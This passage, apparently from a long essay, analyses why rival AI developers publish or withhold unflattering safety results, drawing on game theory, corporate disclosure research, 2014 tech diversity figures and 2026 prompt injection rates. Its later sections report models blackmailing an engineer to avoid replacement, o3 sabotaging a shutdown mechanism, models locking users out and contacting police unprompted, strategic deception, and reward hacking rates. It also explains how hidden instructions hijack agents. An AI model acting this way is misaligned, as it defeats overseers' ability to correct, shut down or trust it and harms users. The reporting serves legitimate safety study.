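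This is a problem for the idea that the disadvantage of publishing first keeps everyone silent. The idea works only if A doubts that B will follow, or if A is waiting for the chance to publish second. A has reason to doubt B, which may never have run the test, or may have a result so much worse than A's that it would lose far more than 2 by publishing. If B doesn't follow, A ends up with −2, so A again needs to be more than two-thirds sure that B will. Even if both developers are certain that the other would follow, the follower gets 4 and the leader gets 1, so each may delay in the hope that the other publishes first.

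In the prisoner's dilemma, B would stay silent even if A published, because silence would give B a payoff of 3 instead of 2, so A doesn't publish. Outsiders can use this to make a rough guess about which game the developers are in. If silent developers publish comparable results soon after a rival does, they were probably in an assurance game. If they stay silent, they may be in a prisoner's dilemma, but they may also think that one publication was enough, or have nothing to publish.

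### Does the blame stay with the publisher?

A bad safety result probably also harms developers other than the one that published it, although we have assumed otherwise so far. The leading AI developers train their models in similar ways. If developer A's agent leaks data because of a weakness in methods that they all use, A's result is also evidence about developer B's agent.

Suppose readers expected both agents to leak data in 10% of tests, and A then reports 40%. If readers attribute half of the 30-point difference to shared methods and half to something specific to A, their best guess for B rises to 25%, or higher if they also hold B's silence against it. If B's true rate is 15%, A's report gives B a reason to publish, because 15% is now lower than readers expect.

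A large enough spillover turns the prisoner's dilemma above into an assurance game. Suppose a silent developer loses h when its rival publishes a bad number, while readers judge a developer that publishes by its own figure. With h = 2, once A has published, B gets 3 − 2 = 1 by staying silent and 2 by publishing, so B publishes too. In general, this requires h to be greater than c − b.

But B may also gain from A's bad number, because some of A's customers may switch to B. In the assurance game, B got 4 by following A and 3 by staying silent. If A's lost customers are worth more than 1 to a silent B, B does better by staying silent, and the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Rivals therefore have a reason to stay silent even when the harm to the whole industry gives them a reason to publish their own results.

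Whether a bad safety result mostly hurts the supplier that publishes it or all suppliers probably depends on what customers were deciding. A bank that has already decided to buy an AI system may choose a supplier that has published nothing. A hospital still deciding whether to use AI may delay, which hurts every supplier. The effect also depends on what the result shows, because readers will tend to blame the technology for an attack that works on every model, and the company for a badly configured server.

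Experiments suggest that people generalise from one AI system to others. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) gave about 720 Americans a story about either a chatbot or a human assistant at work. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it installed ordinary software. People who read the malicious version thought worse of the assistant and of other assistants of the same kind, whether chatbot or human. The effect on opinions of the group was about as strong for humans as for chatbots.

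A follow-up with 684 people gave the assistant a name and asked about AIs or humans in general. The bad behaviour still lowered opinions of AIs but no longer affected opinions of humans. Manoli and colleagues also describe 13 experiments by Longoni and others, with more than 3,000 people, on mistakes in government welfare programmes. An AI system's mistake lowered trust in other AI systems more than a person's mistake lowered trust in other people.

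These results make it unlikely that all the blame stays with one developer. They don't show that rivals that publish nothing lose on balance, though, because the participants weren't choosing between companies, and they read about sabotage, which is more vivid than a failure rate from a published test.

strategy+business' *Understanding the Ricochet Effect of Bad News* explains that investors can also drive down share prices across an industry when one company announces bad news, because they know that its competitors use similar technology and face similar conditions.

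Spillover can also give a whole industry a reason to stay silent. If h is greater than b, A's publication leaves a silent B worse off than if nobody had published. B might then publish too, but it would still prefer that A hadn't, and it might press A beforehand not to. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) lists the damage that an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would do to the industry's shared reputation as one of AI developers' collective action problems. After the real accident, according to OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), the nuclear power industry set up and funded an organisation that evaluates plants and shares the results within the industry. That cooperation is an encouraging precedent for telling competitors about safety problems, though less so for telling the public.

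### What makes cooperation easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked when competing AI companies will cooperate on safety. By cooperation the three, who were then at OpenAI, meant investing enough in safety while trusting rivals to do the same, rather than publishing results. But they analyse it with the same kind of two-by-two table, and the five factors that they think help cooperation carry over to publishing:

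| Factor | Meaning when applied to publishing | Example in the assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each developer expects the other to publish | p rises |
| Shared upside | Publishing together pays more | 4 becomes 5 |
| Low exposure | Publishing alone hurts less | −2 becomes −1 |
| Low advantage | Staying silent while a rival publishes pays less | 3 becomes 2 |
| Shared downside | Joint silence pays less | 0 becomes −1 |

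Any one of the four changes in payoff lowers the confidence each developer needs from 67% to 50%. A policymaker who faces an assurance game can therefore pick whichever change is easiest to make. For instance, protecting a lone publisher from lawsuits would lower its exposure, and customers would reduce the advantage of silence if they asked every supplier for the same figure.

The prisoner's dilemma is harder to solve than the assurance game, or stag hunt, as Askell and colleagues also note. After A publishes, B stays silent because it gets 3 from silence and only 2 from publishing, and more trust doesn't change that. Lower exposure or a worse shared downside could persuade at most one of the two to publish. To get both to publish, somebody has to raise the shared upside or reduce the advantage of silence. Askell and colleagues also point out that trust backfires in games where each side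 wants to do the opposite of the other, such as the volunteer's dilemma.

OpenAI uses USB connectors as an example of low advantage, since a manufacturer gains little by departing from the standard when its product won't fit most devices. A standard format for safety results would have the same effect only if readers ignored or distrusted developers that didn't use it, and few readers seem likely to do so now.

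Repeated interaction may help more. Developers release new models every few months, and Askell and colleagues argue that companies cooperate more easily when they meet repeatedly, since they can reward cooperation and punish a failure to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose each developer publishes until the other stops, then never publishes again. A developer that stops first gets 3 instead of 2 in that round and 0 in every later round. If it values each round at a fraction d of the one before, continuing to publish is worth 2/(1 − d), which is at least 3 whenever d is at least one-third. Companies that expect to be in business next year should easily meet that condition.

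However, joint silence is also stable in the repeated game, so one developer still has to publish first. Developers must also be able to tell when a rival has stopped cooperating. Askell and colleagues concede that this may not be possible, which makes their split between cooperating and defecting too simple. A rival that publishes its system card a few weeks late, or switches to an easier test, hasn't clearly broken an agreement. Overlooking such cases weakens the agreement, but retaliating may end it over a misunderstanding, so Askell and colleagues think some forgiveness is useful.

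### When rivals doubt the warning

Customers, officials and rivals all read safety results, and publishing some of them amounts to asking everyone to slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) studies two competing AI labs, each with its own private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. A lab that receives a warning has to consider whether its rival exaggerated the danger to get ahead.

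Under these conditions, even a compelling warning can fail to get the two labs to act together. Each fears losing its position, so it demands more evidence of danger than it should before acting. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap. A lab can make the problem worse by sharing only its most alarming evidence, because its rival then has reason to distrust whatever it shares.

Developers who disclose results selectively usually hide the bad ones so that customers will think their model is safe. But a developer might also publish only its worst results, to make rivals think their own similar models are dangerous. An outsider who sees a bad result may not know which temptation the publisher faced, so even an unflattering result isn't automatically believable.

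In the model, a warning is most credible when the rival can almost verify it for itself. This lowers the return to publishing alone. In the two-developer game, every publication was worth b, but a result that rivals don't believe is worth less than b until a second developer confirms it. The silent rival also benefits less from such a result, so waiting may not become more attractive. A first publisher can reduce the problem by releasing enough of its test for others to repeat it, provided this doesn't help attackers.

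### Bad news in company accounts

Companies that expect poor profits can warn investors before the official results come out. Tse and Tucker (2010), in *Within-industry timing of earnings warnings*, suspected that managers issue these warnings soon after competitors do, so that investors blame the industry rather than the managers. They found that firms sped up their warnings after competitors had issued theirs. An industry-wide shock could produce the same pattern, as could managers learning from a competitor's warning that their own prospects were worse than they had thought. After testing such explanations, Tse and Tucker concluded that the warnings clustered mainly because of herding.

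This is probably the closest evidence from another field for the claim that publishing bad news harms a company less once others have done so. It shows that managers act as if this were true, but doesn't measure how much harm they avoid. *Peer performance and the asymmetric timeliness of earnings recognition* also finds that managers disclose bad news promptly when similar firms do poorly, but attributes this to investor demands rather than herding. If that is right, a first publication leads others to publish mainly by prompting readers to ask questions, and AI developers whose customers don't ask would feel little pressure to follow.

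Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer show in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* that bad news can cluster even if managers don't care about hiding their own among other firms' bad news. In their model, as in Dye's, a firm with a poor result can pretend it has no result. Then news about the whole industry comes out.

Bad industry news has two opposing effects on whether a firm discloses its own result. Investors think less of silent firms after the news, so a firm with a mediocre result looks better if it reveals it. But the news also makes it more likely that the firm's own result is bad, and so less likely to be worth revealing. Acharya and colleagues find that these effects cancel exactly if the firm had no chance to speak before the news arrived.

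Disclosures cluster when firms could have published earlier. A firm with a fairly good result may have held it back because publishing would have given up the chance that good industry news would lift its share price even further. If the industry news is bad, that chance is gone, and the firm publishes immediately to show that it is better than investors now fear. Good industry news, by contrast, slows disclosure.

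The model also implies that firms should stop disclosing information just before a scheduled announcement, since they lose little by waiting to see what it contains. An AI developer that knew an outside tester would publish a comparison next month would have the same reason to hold back its own result. If the comparison were disappointing, many developers might then publish at around the same time.

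Acharya and colleagues briefly consider a case closer to that of rival AI developers, in which two firms watch each other instead of an outside announcement. They expect the same clustering but didn't solve this version because the calculations were too difficult. They contrast their model with an older one by Dye and Sridhar, in which firms tend to receive news at the same time. In that model, each disclosure suggests to investors that the silent firms have news too, so good and bad results both cluster. This could happen in AI if one developer's result from a new test led readers to assume that its rivals had also run the test.

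All of this evidence is about when companies disclose their results. A company that doesn't warn its investors must still report its profits eventually, so silence only delays the news. An AI developer can often permanently withhold a safety result it isn't required to publish, which makes silence more tempting than it is for a company with a bad quarter.

### Google's workforce figures of 2014

Technology companies once kept the make-up of their workforces secret, and the first to publish did prompt the others to follow. Fairchild (2014) recalls in *Why Google voluntarily released dismal diversity numbers* that Google, Apple and Facebook had persuaded the US Labor Department to treat their figures on employees' race and gender as trade secrets. In May 2014 Google told its shareholders that it would publish. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, then asked other companies whether they would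 do the same. Netflix said it had no plans to, LinkedIn said it didn't release such figures, and Apple, Facebook and Yahoo didn't reply (KQED, *Google Aside, Most Silicon Valley Companies Not Releasing Diversity Stats*).

Google published its workforce diversity figures on 28 May 2014. Laszlo Bock, then its head of personnel, wrote in *Getting to work on diversity at Google* that "we now realize we were wrong" to be reluctant to publish such figures (Bock, 2014). The PBS NewsHour, which had the figures first, ran them under the headline *Google finally discloses its diversity record, and it's not good* (Jacobson, 2014). Women held 17% of Google's technical jobs, which Jacobson called strikingly below other industry averages.

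LinkedIn published its workforce figures on 12 June, about two weeks after Google. Kopytoff (2014) reported that 70% of Google's employees were men, an "even greater imbalance" than at LinkedIn, where the share was 61%. Google's earlier figure therefore made LinkedIn's look better. Yahoo and Facebook published before the end of June and Twitter in July, and by the end of August Fortune (2014) had ranked at least 14 companies. Google's figure was typical among its largest competitors. Women made up 30% of the workforce at Google, Apple and Twitter, 31% at Facebook and 28% at Microsoft.

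The coverage changed as more companies published their figures. Slate's *When It Comes to Diversity in Tech, Companies Find Safety in Numbers* (2014) noted how similar the first four companies were and argued that attention had moved from any one of them to the industry. The later companies also copied Google's admission that it had more work to do, so Google had at least influenced how they discussed the problem. An anonymous source told Slate that companies had met over the previous two months to discuss sharing their figures but had decided nothing.

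LinkedIn's change of mind is consistent with an assurance game. LinkedIn declined to publish before Google did, then published soon afterwards. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would have stayed silent and let Google take the criticism. But the companies also faced pressure from the same campaign. Fortune (2014) attributed the releases to the Rev. Jesse Jackson, who had publicly criticised the big technology companies for guarding their figures. Some of them might have published that summer even if Google hadn't.

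Hewlett-Packard published its figures before Google did. KQED found that it had been doing so for more than a decade and that few competitors had copied it. Kopytoff listed Hewlett-Packard among the companies that still declined to publish, so its figures can't have been widely known. A first publication seems to put pressure on others only if the publisher is prominent or an audience is already asking for the information.

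Google also did not have a free choice between publishing and lasting secrecy. A Mother Jones reporter had obtained government figures for the ten largest technology firms through a records request and had asked Google for comment two weeks before Google published. Fairchild suggests that Google may have wanted to look as if it was acting on its own initiative. When a bad number is likely to come out anyway, a company loses much less by publishing first, because silence no longer protects it.

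Workforce figures are also easier to compare than safety results, since the percentage of women means much the same at Google as at Yahoo. Large American companies already had to report these figures to the government, so everyone knew that the companies that hadn't published them had them. An AI developer that follows a rival can use a different test and may plausibly say that it never ran the rival's. The 2014 episode therefore shows how quickly companies can follow one another when conditions are favourable, and AI developers will probably be slower.

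UnHerd (2025) reported in November that Google, Microsoft and Meta had stopped publishing workforce diversity data after about a decade. Microsoft told ESG Dive (2025) that it would use stories and videos instead of a traditional report. Many American companies were removing diversity language from their financial filings at the time. The end of publication is also consistent with an assurance game, in which joint silence is as stable as joint publication. But the political climate had changed for all three companies at once, so they may not have been following one another.

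## A number with nothing to compare it to: prompt injection rates in 2026

The prompt injection rates that developers published in 2026 show how hard it is to compare safety results. A prompt injection attack hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page or a file. If the agent follows them, it may leak its user's private data or make a payment the user didn't authorize. Every company that sells agents has this problem, but early in the year Anthropic was the only one of the three leading developers to publish detailed rates, so readers had little to compare them with.

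### Anthropic's rates in February

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, Anthropic gave attack success rates for four kinds of work. These are the rates for the model's standard thinking mode:

| Kind of work | Tries per scenario | Without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 | 0% | 0% |
| Using a web browser | 10 | 2.8% | 0.8% |
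| Calling software tools | 100 | 14.8% | Not reported |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 85.7% | 64.3% |

The highest rate with extended thinking, in which the model reasons for longer before it acts, was 78.6%. The technology news site VentureBeat gave that figure as the top of Anthropic's range, but the next row of the card lists 85.7%.

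Both figures come from a small test. They are consistent with the 14 computer-use cases that Anthropic describes in a later card, which would mean the attacker eventually succeeded in 11 cases (78.6%) and 12 cases (85.7%). Anthropic had also made the test severe, with an attacker optimised against Claude and hidden instructions that the model could always come across, so it expected real attacks to succeed less often.

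Anthropic could have published a much lower rate by reporting only its older computer-use test. Its previous model, Opus 4.5, had already scored 0% on that test with extended thinking, so Anthropic asked the security company Gray Swan for a stronger attacker. On the old test, Opus 4.6 also scored 0% with extended thinking, and about 7% over 200 tries without it. Anthropic published those results too, but said it would use the harder test from then on. Without safeguards, Opus 4.6 did at least as well as Opus 4.5 in every setting of the harder test. A reader who saw only that the rate had gone from 0% to 78.6% would have concluded that the newer model was far less safe.

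The card also included a bad result that Anthropic couldn't explain. Extended thinking made the model easier to attack when it called software tools, raising the attack success rate over 100 tries from 14.8% to 21.7%. Gray Swan ran that test and kept the scenarios secret, so Anthropic couldn't look into the cause.

Rivals published much less. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI gave benchmark scores for prompt injection in its card for GPT-5.2, but didn't break them down by kind of work or show how they changed over repeated attempts. In its card for Gemini 3, Google claimed "increased resistance to prompt injections" compared with older models but gave no absolute rates.

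### The 31.5% in May

By May, the success rate of attacks on Anthropic's newest model was close to 0% in the company's automated browser test too, so Anthropic worked with professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, to build 129 harder web environments. Anthropic reported in Claude Opus 4.8's model card on 28 May that 31.5% of attempts against the model in these environments succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them. At least one of ten attempts succeeded in 62.8% of the environments without safeguards and in 3.9% with them.

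In February Anthropic had reported that 0.29% of browser attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking and no safeguards. The test then changed, so a reader comparing the two cards might have wrongly concluded that Claude had become a hundred times easier to hijack in under four months. On the new test, Opus 4.8 did better than two older models, Opus 4.7 (40.0%) and Sonnet 4.6 (50.7%). The comparison with Opus 4.7 may make Opus 4.8 look more robust than it is, because the red-teamers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7 and then reused them. Anthropic acknowledged that these attacks might have missed weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8.

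Some results got worse. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single prompt injection attempt without safeguards succeeded 7.14% of the time, up from 0.46% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic described this as a middle ground between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, which is accurate but understates a fifteenfold increase. For coding, it acknowledged a "slight regression" with safeguards on, from 0.43% to 2.09%, and argued that the new model better balanced resisting attacks with avoiding false alarms.

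### Why 31.5% and 0.963 can't be ranked

GPT-5.5 came out a month before Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports one score for prompt injection, covering known attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services such as email. Higher scores are better. The score rose from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 to 0.971 for GPT-5.2 and 0.998 for GPT-5.4, then fell to 0.963 for GPT-5.5, a drop OpenAI published without comment.

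If the score is the share of attacks the model resisted, the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, thought the earlier score of 99.8% was far too high for a realistic test, and complained that OpenAI hadn't said exactly what it was measuring.

It is tempting to put the 3.7% next to Anthropic's figures. Against 31.5%, OpenAI's model looks more than eight times safer. Against 0.5%, Anthropic's looks seven times safer. Neither comparison means anything, because the two tests have almost nothing in common:

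| | Anthropic, Opus 4.8 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | Using a web browser | Reading from connectors |
| Attacks | New ones from professional red-teamers | Known ones |
| Tries | 10 per environment | Not stated |
| Safeguards | Results without and with them | Not stated |
| Better result | Lower | Higher |

Turning OpenAI's score upside down fixes only the last row. For the rest, somebody would have to run both models through the same test.

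Google and Meta were no easier to compare. VentureBeat reviewed the four companies' disclosures and found no prompt injection rate for Gemini 3. For Meta, it found a test in which LlamaFirewall, a set of protective tools, cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75% on a public benchmark of 97 tasks. Those figures show how much the tools help on that benchmark, but not how well a particular Meta product would resist attacks.

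VentureBeat's careful review wrongly described the browser attacker as adapting in real time, when the red-teamers had prepared their attacks on an older model. A specialist reporter who had all four companies' documents made this mistake, so most customers probably won't do better.

### What reporters and customers made of it

VentureBeat wrote in May that the 31.5% figure only looks like a liability, and called it "the one solid piece of ground" in the comparison, since OpenAI, Google and Meta had published nothing like it. But the article opened with the figure and repeated it in the title of a chart about how often attackers had "hijacked" Anthropic's browser agent, so someone who only skimmed it would have thought less of Anthropic.

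The article also advised buyers to treat any kind of work as untested if the supplier had published no rate for it. In February, VentureBeat had similarly told security managers to count missing data as a risk. This is close to how readers treat silence in the unravelling argument. However, both articles come from one trade publication, written for people whose job is to question suppliers, so we can't tell from them how a general newspaper's readers would have taken the same number.

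The February article also shows a drawback of publishing. Shortly before Opus 4.6 came out, researchers at the security firm PromptArmor found a way to steal users' files through Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product. VentureBeat linked this to the weakness Anthropic had disclosed in its system card. If the same thing happened to a company that had published no rate, journalists would have no such disclosure to link it to.

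We have very little evidence of what customers did. VentureBeat wrote in February that procurement teams were "starting to ask" for such figures, but it didn't name a team or a source. Its May article quotes two security executives on the danger in general, but mentions no customer that left Anthropic, chose it, or demanded the same figures from a rival. The 31.5% was a bad number that attracted attention, but we don't know whether it reduced sales.

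Some customers had good reason to care about the worse figure. VentureBeat pointed out that the 0.5% figure applied to Anthropic's own browser products with all their safeguards, and that companies building on the bare model wouldn't get those safeguards.

Rivals were also slow to follow. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card came out 11 weeks after Anthropic's February card and still gave only one score. OpenAI later published somewhat more. Tabbit's *OpenAI system card* (2026), a summary that Tabbit marks as unverified, lists a perfect 1.000 on connectors and 0.910 on search and function calls for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of OpenAI's next model. This response was much slower and weaker than LinkedIn's, which came two weeks after Google's workforce figures, and OpenAI may well have added the second score for its own reasons.

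### Rivals on the same test

Outsiders had compared the developers' models before May. In March Gray Swan published the results of a three-week competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The US standards agency NIST says its AI center, CAISI, took part, along with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers.

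In April, Anthropic's card for another model, Mythos Preview, included results for 14 models on an older Gray Swan test. In a summary of the card in *Prompt Injection Robustness*, hugobowne noted that Gemini models were the most vulnerable, at up to 75.6% over 100 tries. The Opus 4.8 card also included a comparison, from a one-week contest that Anthropic and Gray Swan had run. Red-teamers attacked models without knowing which was which, and Opus 4.8 did better than all comparable rivals.

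A reader who knew all this in May could have guessed that rival browser agents were probably no safer. VentureBeat mentioned the contest but not the rivals' results. The useful comparison existed, but it covered different kinds of work from the 31.5% figure and was much less striking.

The comparison became prominent in July, with Claude Opus 5. Anthropic had by then dropped the older Gray Swan test because its models were scoring too well for the results to be informative. It replaced it with one built with Gray Swan, the British and American institutes and other developers, which used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Anthropic reported how often an attacker succeeded within 15 tries:

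| Model | Developer | Attack success within 15 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

GPT-5.5 had scored 0.963 on OpenAI's own test, but about one in five attackers succeeded against it here. If Tabbit's summary is right, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as badly after a perfect score on connectors. The results are compatible. A single try against Sol succeeded only 3.1% of the time, so much of the difference comes from letting the attacker try again. The attacks and the kinds of work also differed.

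A comparison in the winner's own system card deserves some suspicion. Anthropic helped build the test and decided when to publish the results. But the testing conditions probably favoured its rivals. Claude models ran without extra safeguards, while the other models ran as their developers offered them to the public, possibly with safeguards on. Anthropic also warned that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result wasn't directly comparable, because the competition that supplied the attacks had used that model as a target.

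Anthropic's browser figures also improved. On the 129 environments from May, 3.7% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards, compared with 31.5% against Opus 4.8. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, none succeeded. But progress was uneven across its models. Without safeguards, the rate was 0.93% for Sonnet 5 and 29.7% for Mythos 5, despite Mythos 5's good score on the shared test.

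The coverage was much friendlier than in May. The Decoder's headline was *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, though the article explained that the 0% depended on the extra safeguards. The security expert Bruce Schneier reprinted Anthropic's comparison with its rivals. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) wrote that preventing these attacks is impossible in general, but "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases". The results had improved since May and also came with rivals' scores, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

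### Gray Swan's tracker

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 tests comparing models from many developers. This time Google's models resisted prompt injection best. Attackers succeeded within 15 tries 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind, iAfrica reported. Two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3% of the time and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, failed 64.7%, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

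The gap between 2.3% and 2.5% is too small to mean much. Comparing Argon's 2.3% with the 2.0% that Anthropic reported for Opus 5 in July would also be a mistake. Both tests allowed 15 tries, but Gray Swan may have changed the attacks in between.

Google's result complicates the assumption that silence means bad news. Google had published no absolute rates for Gemini 3, and suspicion would have been justified in the spring, when Gemini models came last in two comparisons. It would have been badly wrong about Gemini 4. By then Google had started to publish a rate of its own, the 0% it reported for Carbon in October. This fits the theory's prediction that a company discloses once its results are good. It doesn't show that Google was hiding good results earlier in the year, since the tracker's figures are for newer models.

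Google did far worse on another of the tracker's tests, which measures how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task, known as reward hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%, while xAI's Grok 4.7 was at 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. Flash is a different model from the two that led on prompt injection, so this doesn't show that resisting one problem makes a model prone to the other. But a buyer who had seen only the prompt injection scores might have trusted every Google model too much.

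Even a low rate of reward hacking can matter. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that developers should aim for "very close to 0%", because agents get many chances to cheat each day. At a rate of 4.1%, an agent with 100 chances would cheat about four times.

How much to trust the tracker depends partly on who pays for it. Its creator, Gray Swan (2026), says it funds the public tests itself, has full editorial control over the findings and follows a published policy on conflicts of interest. It also lets others reuse the data, so they can check its conclusions. Part of the company's money comes from investors, including $40 million raised in May in a round led by the venture capital firms Wing and Madrona, according to *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026).

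But Gray Swan also does private work for the companies it ranks. *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, an article in Forbes' Bosnian edition, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among Gray Swan's clients. Zico Kolter, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan also sells software that protects AI systems from attack, and alarming scores could help it sell more.

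The results are some evidence against favouritism. Google and xAI are clients, and both have models near the bottom on reward hacking. Nvidia developed 12 of the 17 tests with Gray Swan, and its own model came last on prompt injection.

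## What two developers lost and gained by publishing alarming results

Most people who read about prompt injection rates were specialists. In 2025 two rival developers published results that reached a much wider public. Anthropic reported in May that its newest model usually resorted to blackmail in one test, and OpenAI estimated in October how many people talk to ChatGPT about suicide. If publishing alarming results harms a developer, the harm should be visible in these two cases.

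### The blackmail test

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with a system card of about 120 pages. In one group of tests, Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that the company would soon take it offline and replace it, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

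Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said the new system was more capable and shared its values, and more often when they implied that the new system had different values. Earlier Claude models also tried blackmail, but less often.

Anthropic had deliberately closed off every other way for the model to save itself. When milder options existed, the model strongly preferred them, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Anthropic therefore described such extreme actions as "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models. Both "rare" and the 84% figure are accurate, because "rare" describes everything Anthropic saw the model do, while the 84% comes from a situation built to provoke extreme actions.

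The card also included an assessment by Apollo Research, an outside group Anthropic had hired to test an early version of the model. Apollo found more strategic deception in that version than in any other leading model it had studied, and advised against releasing it even inside the company. Anthropic thought the main cause was that the early version followed harmful instructions too readily, a flaw it says it had largely fixed by release.

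### Headlines and backlash

PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* combined the 84% and Apollo's verdict in one headline, as if both described the model on sale. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) had a similar title. Fortune (2025) gave more context below the headline, calling the test "highly contrived" and noting that Anthropic, unlike some rivals, had launched its models with a full safety report.

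*When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) described a backlash on social media, but much of it concerned another result in the card. When Anthropic showed Opus 4 serious wrongdoing by its users and told it to take initiative, the model often took drastic steps, such as locking the users out of systems or emailing the police and the press. Critics objected to this "ratting behavior", and some pointed out that the results would make users distrust the model and the company. Customers arguably had more reason to worry about this than about blackmail, since a business might well tell an AI agent to take initiative.

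Goldman also asked whether the backlash would make other companies less open. There is little evidence that it did. The article's examples were GPT-4.1's missing system card and Gemini 2.5 Pro's late one, but both came before Anthropic's report, so they can't have been a reaction to it. By June 2026 OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had all published some results on deception or scheming for their flagship models, though they might have published more, or sooner, if Anthropic had faced less backlash.

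A developer could also get bad press without publishing anything. Within days of Anthropic's report, the research group Palisade announced that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown.

Goldman quoted the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who said the people who need this information are those trying to keep track of the technology, "a minority in the world". This is awkward for a developer that publishes alarming results, because the headlines reach far more people.

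### Testing rivals' models too

A month later, Anthropic and outside collaborators published a study of 16 models, seven of them Claude models and nine from other developers. The new scenario was similar but not identical. A company told its AI assistant to promote American industrial competitiveness, then changed direction and decided to replace the assistant, and the executive responsible was having an affair. These are some of the results, as VentureBeat's *Anthropic study*, *Good Models, Bad Choices* and iAfrica reported them:

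| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% | Main |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% | Main |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% | Main |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% | Main |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% | Main |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% | Main |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 12% | Adapted |
| o3 | OpenAI | 9% | Adapted |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 1% | Adapted |

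The researchers left o3 and o4-mini out of the main results because both misunderstood the scenario, then tested them on an adapted version. The test changed between Opus 4's 84% and 96% results, so the rise doesn't mean the model got worse.

Anthropic's researchers argued that the consistent results were "not a quirk of any particular company's approach". This is fair for the models at the top of the table, but those at the bottom did much better. iAfrica suggested that OpenAI's training might explain the low rates for o3 and o4-mini, though the misunderstanding makes those rates hard to interpret. The low rates also got less attention. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) gave DeepSeek's 79% as the lowest rate, which made the problem look more uniform than it was.

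In the short run, testing rivals spread the blame. Nolan's headline was about "leading AI models", and VentureBeat's article began with models "from every major provider". VentureBeat also contrasted Anthropic's openness with the limited information other developers had released. Anthropic's own model had tied for the worst result, which made it hard to dismiss the study as an attack on competitors. A developer that can test its rivals' products doesn't have to wait for them to publish, and the rivals gain less by staying silent.

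Publishing worked less well for Anthropic later. In February 2026, a campaign group called ControlAI shared a video clip of Daisy McGregor, Anthropic's UK policy chief. In it, she said that Claude might blackmail an engineer, and agreed when the host asked whether it had also been "ready to kill someone". According to Green's *When AI Blackmail Goes Viral*, the clip got 3.7 million views on X, although it contained nothing new. In the 2025 study, most of the models, not only Claude, had been willing to let an executive die in a scenario that Anthropic called "extremely contrived". Within eight months of the study, a finding about the whole industry was being treated as one about Anthropic, which had reported it.

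Green's essay is the only source here for the number of views, and Anthropic's name would have been attached to the clip anyway, because one of its executives had brought the subject up. But a company that publishes such results probably does often become linked to the subject, because it has the researchers, documents and spokespeople that journalists and campaigners go to whenever the subject comes up again.

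### How Anthropic removed the behaviour

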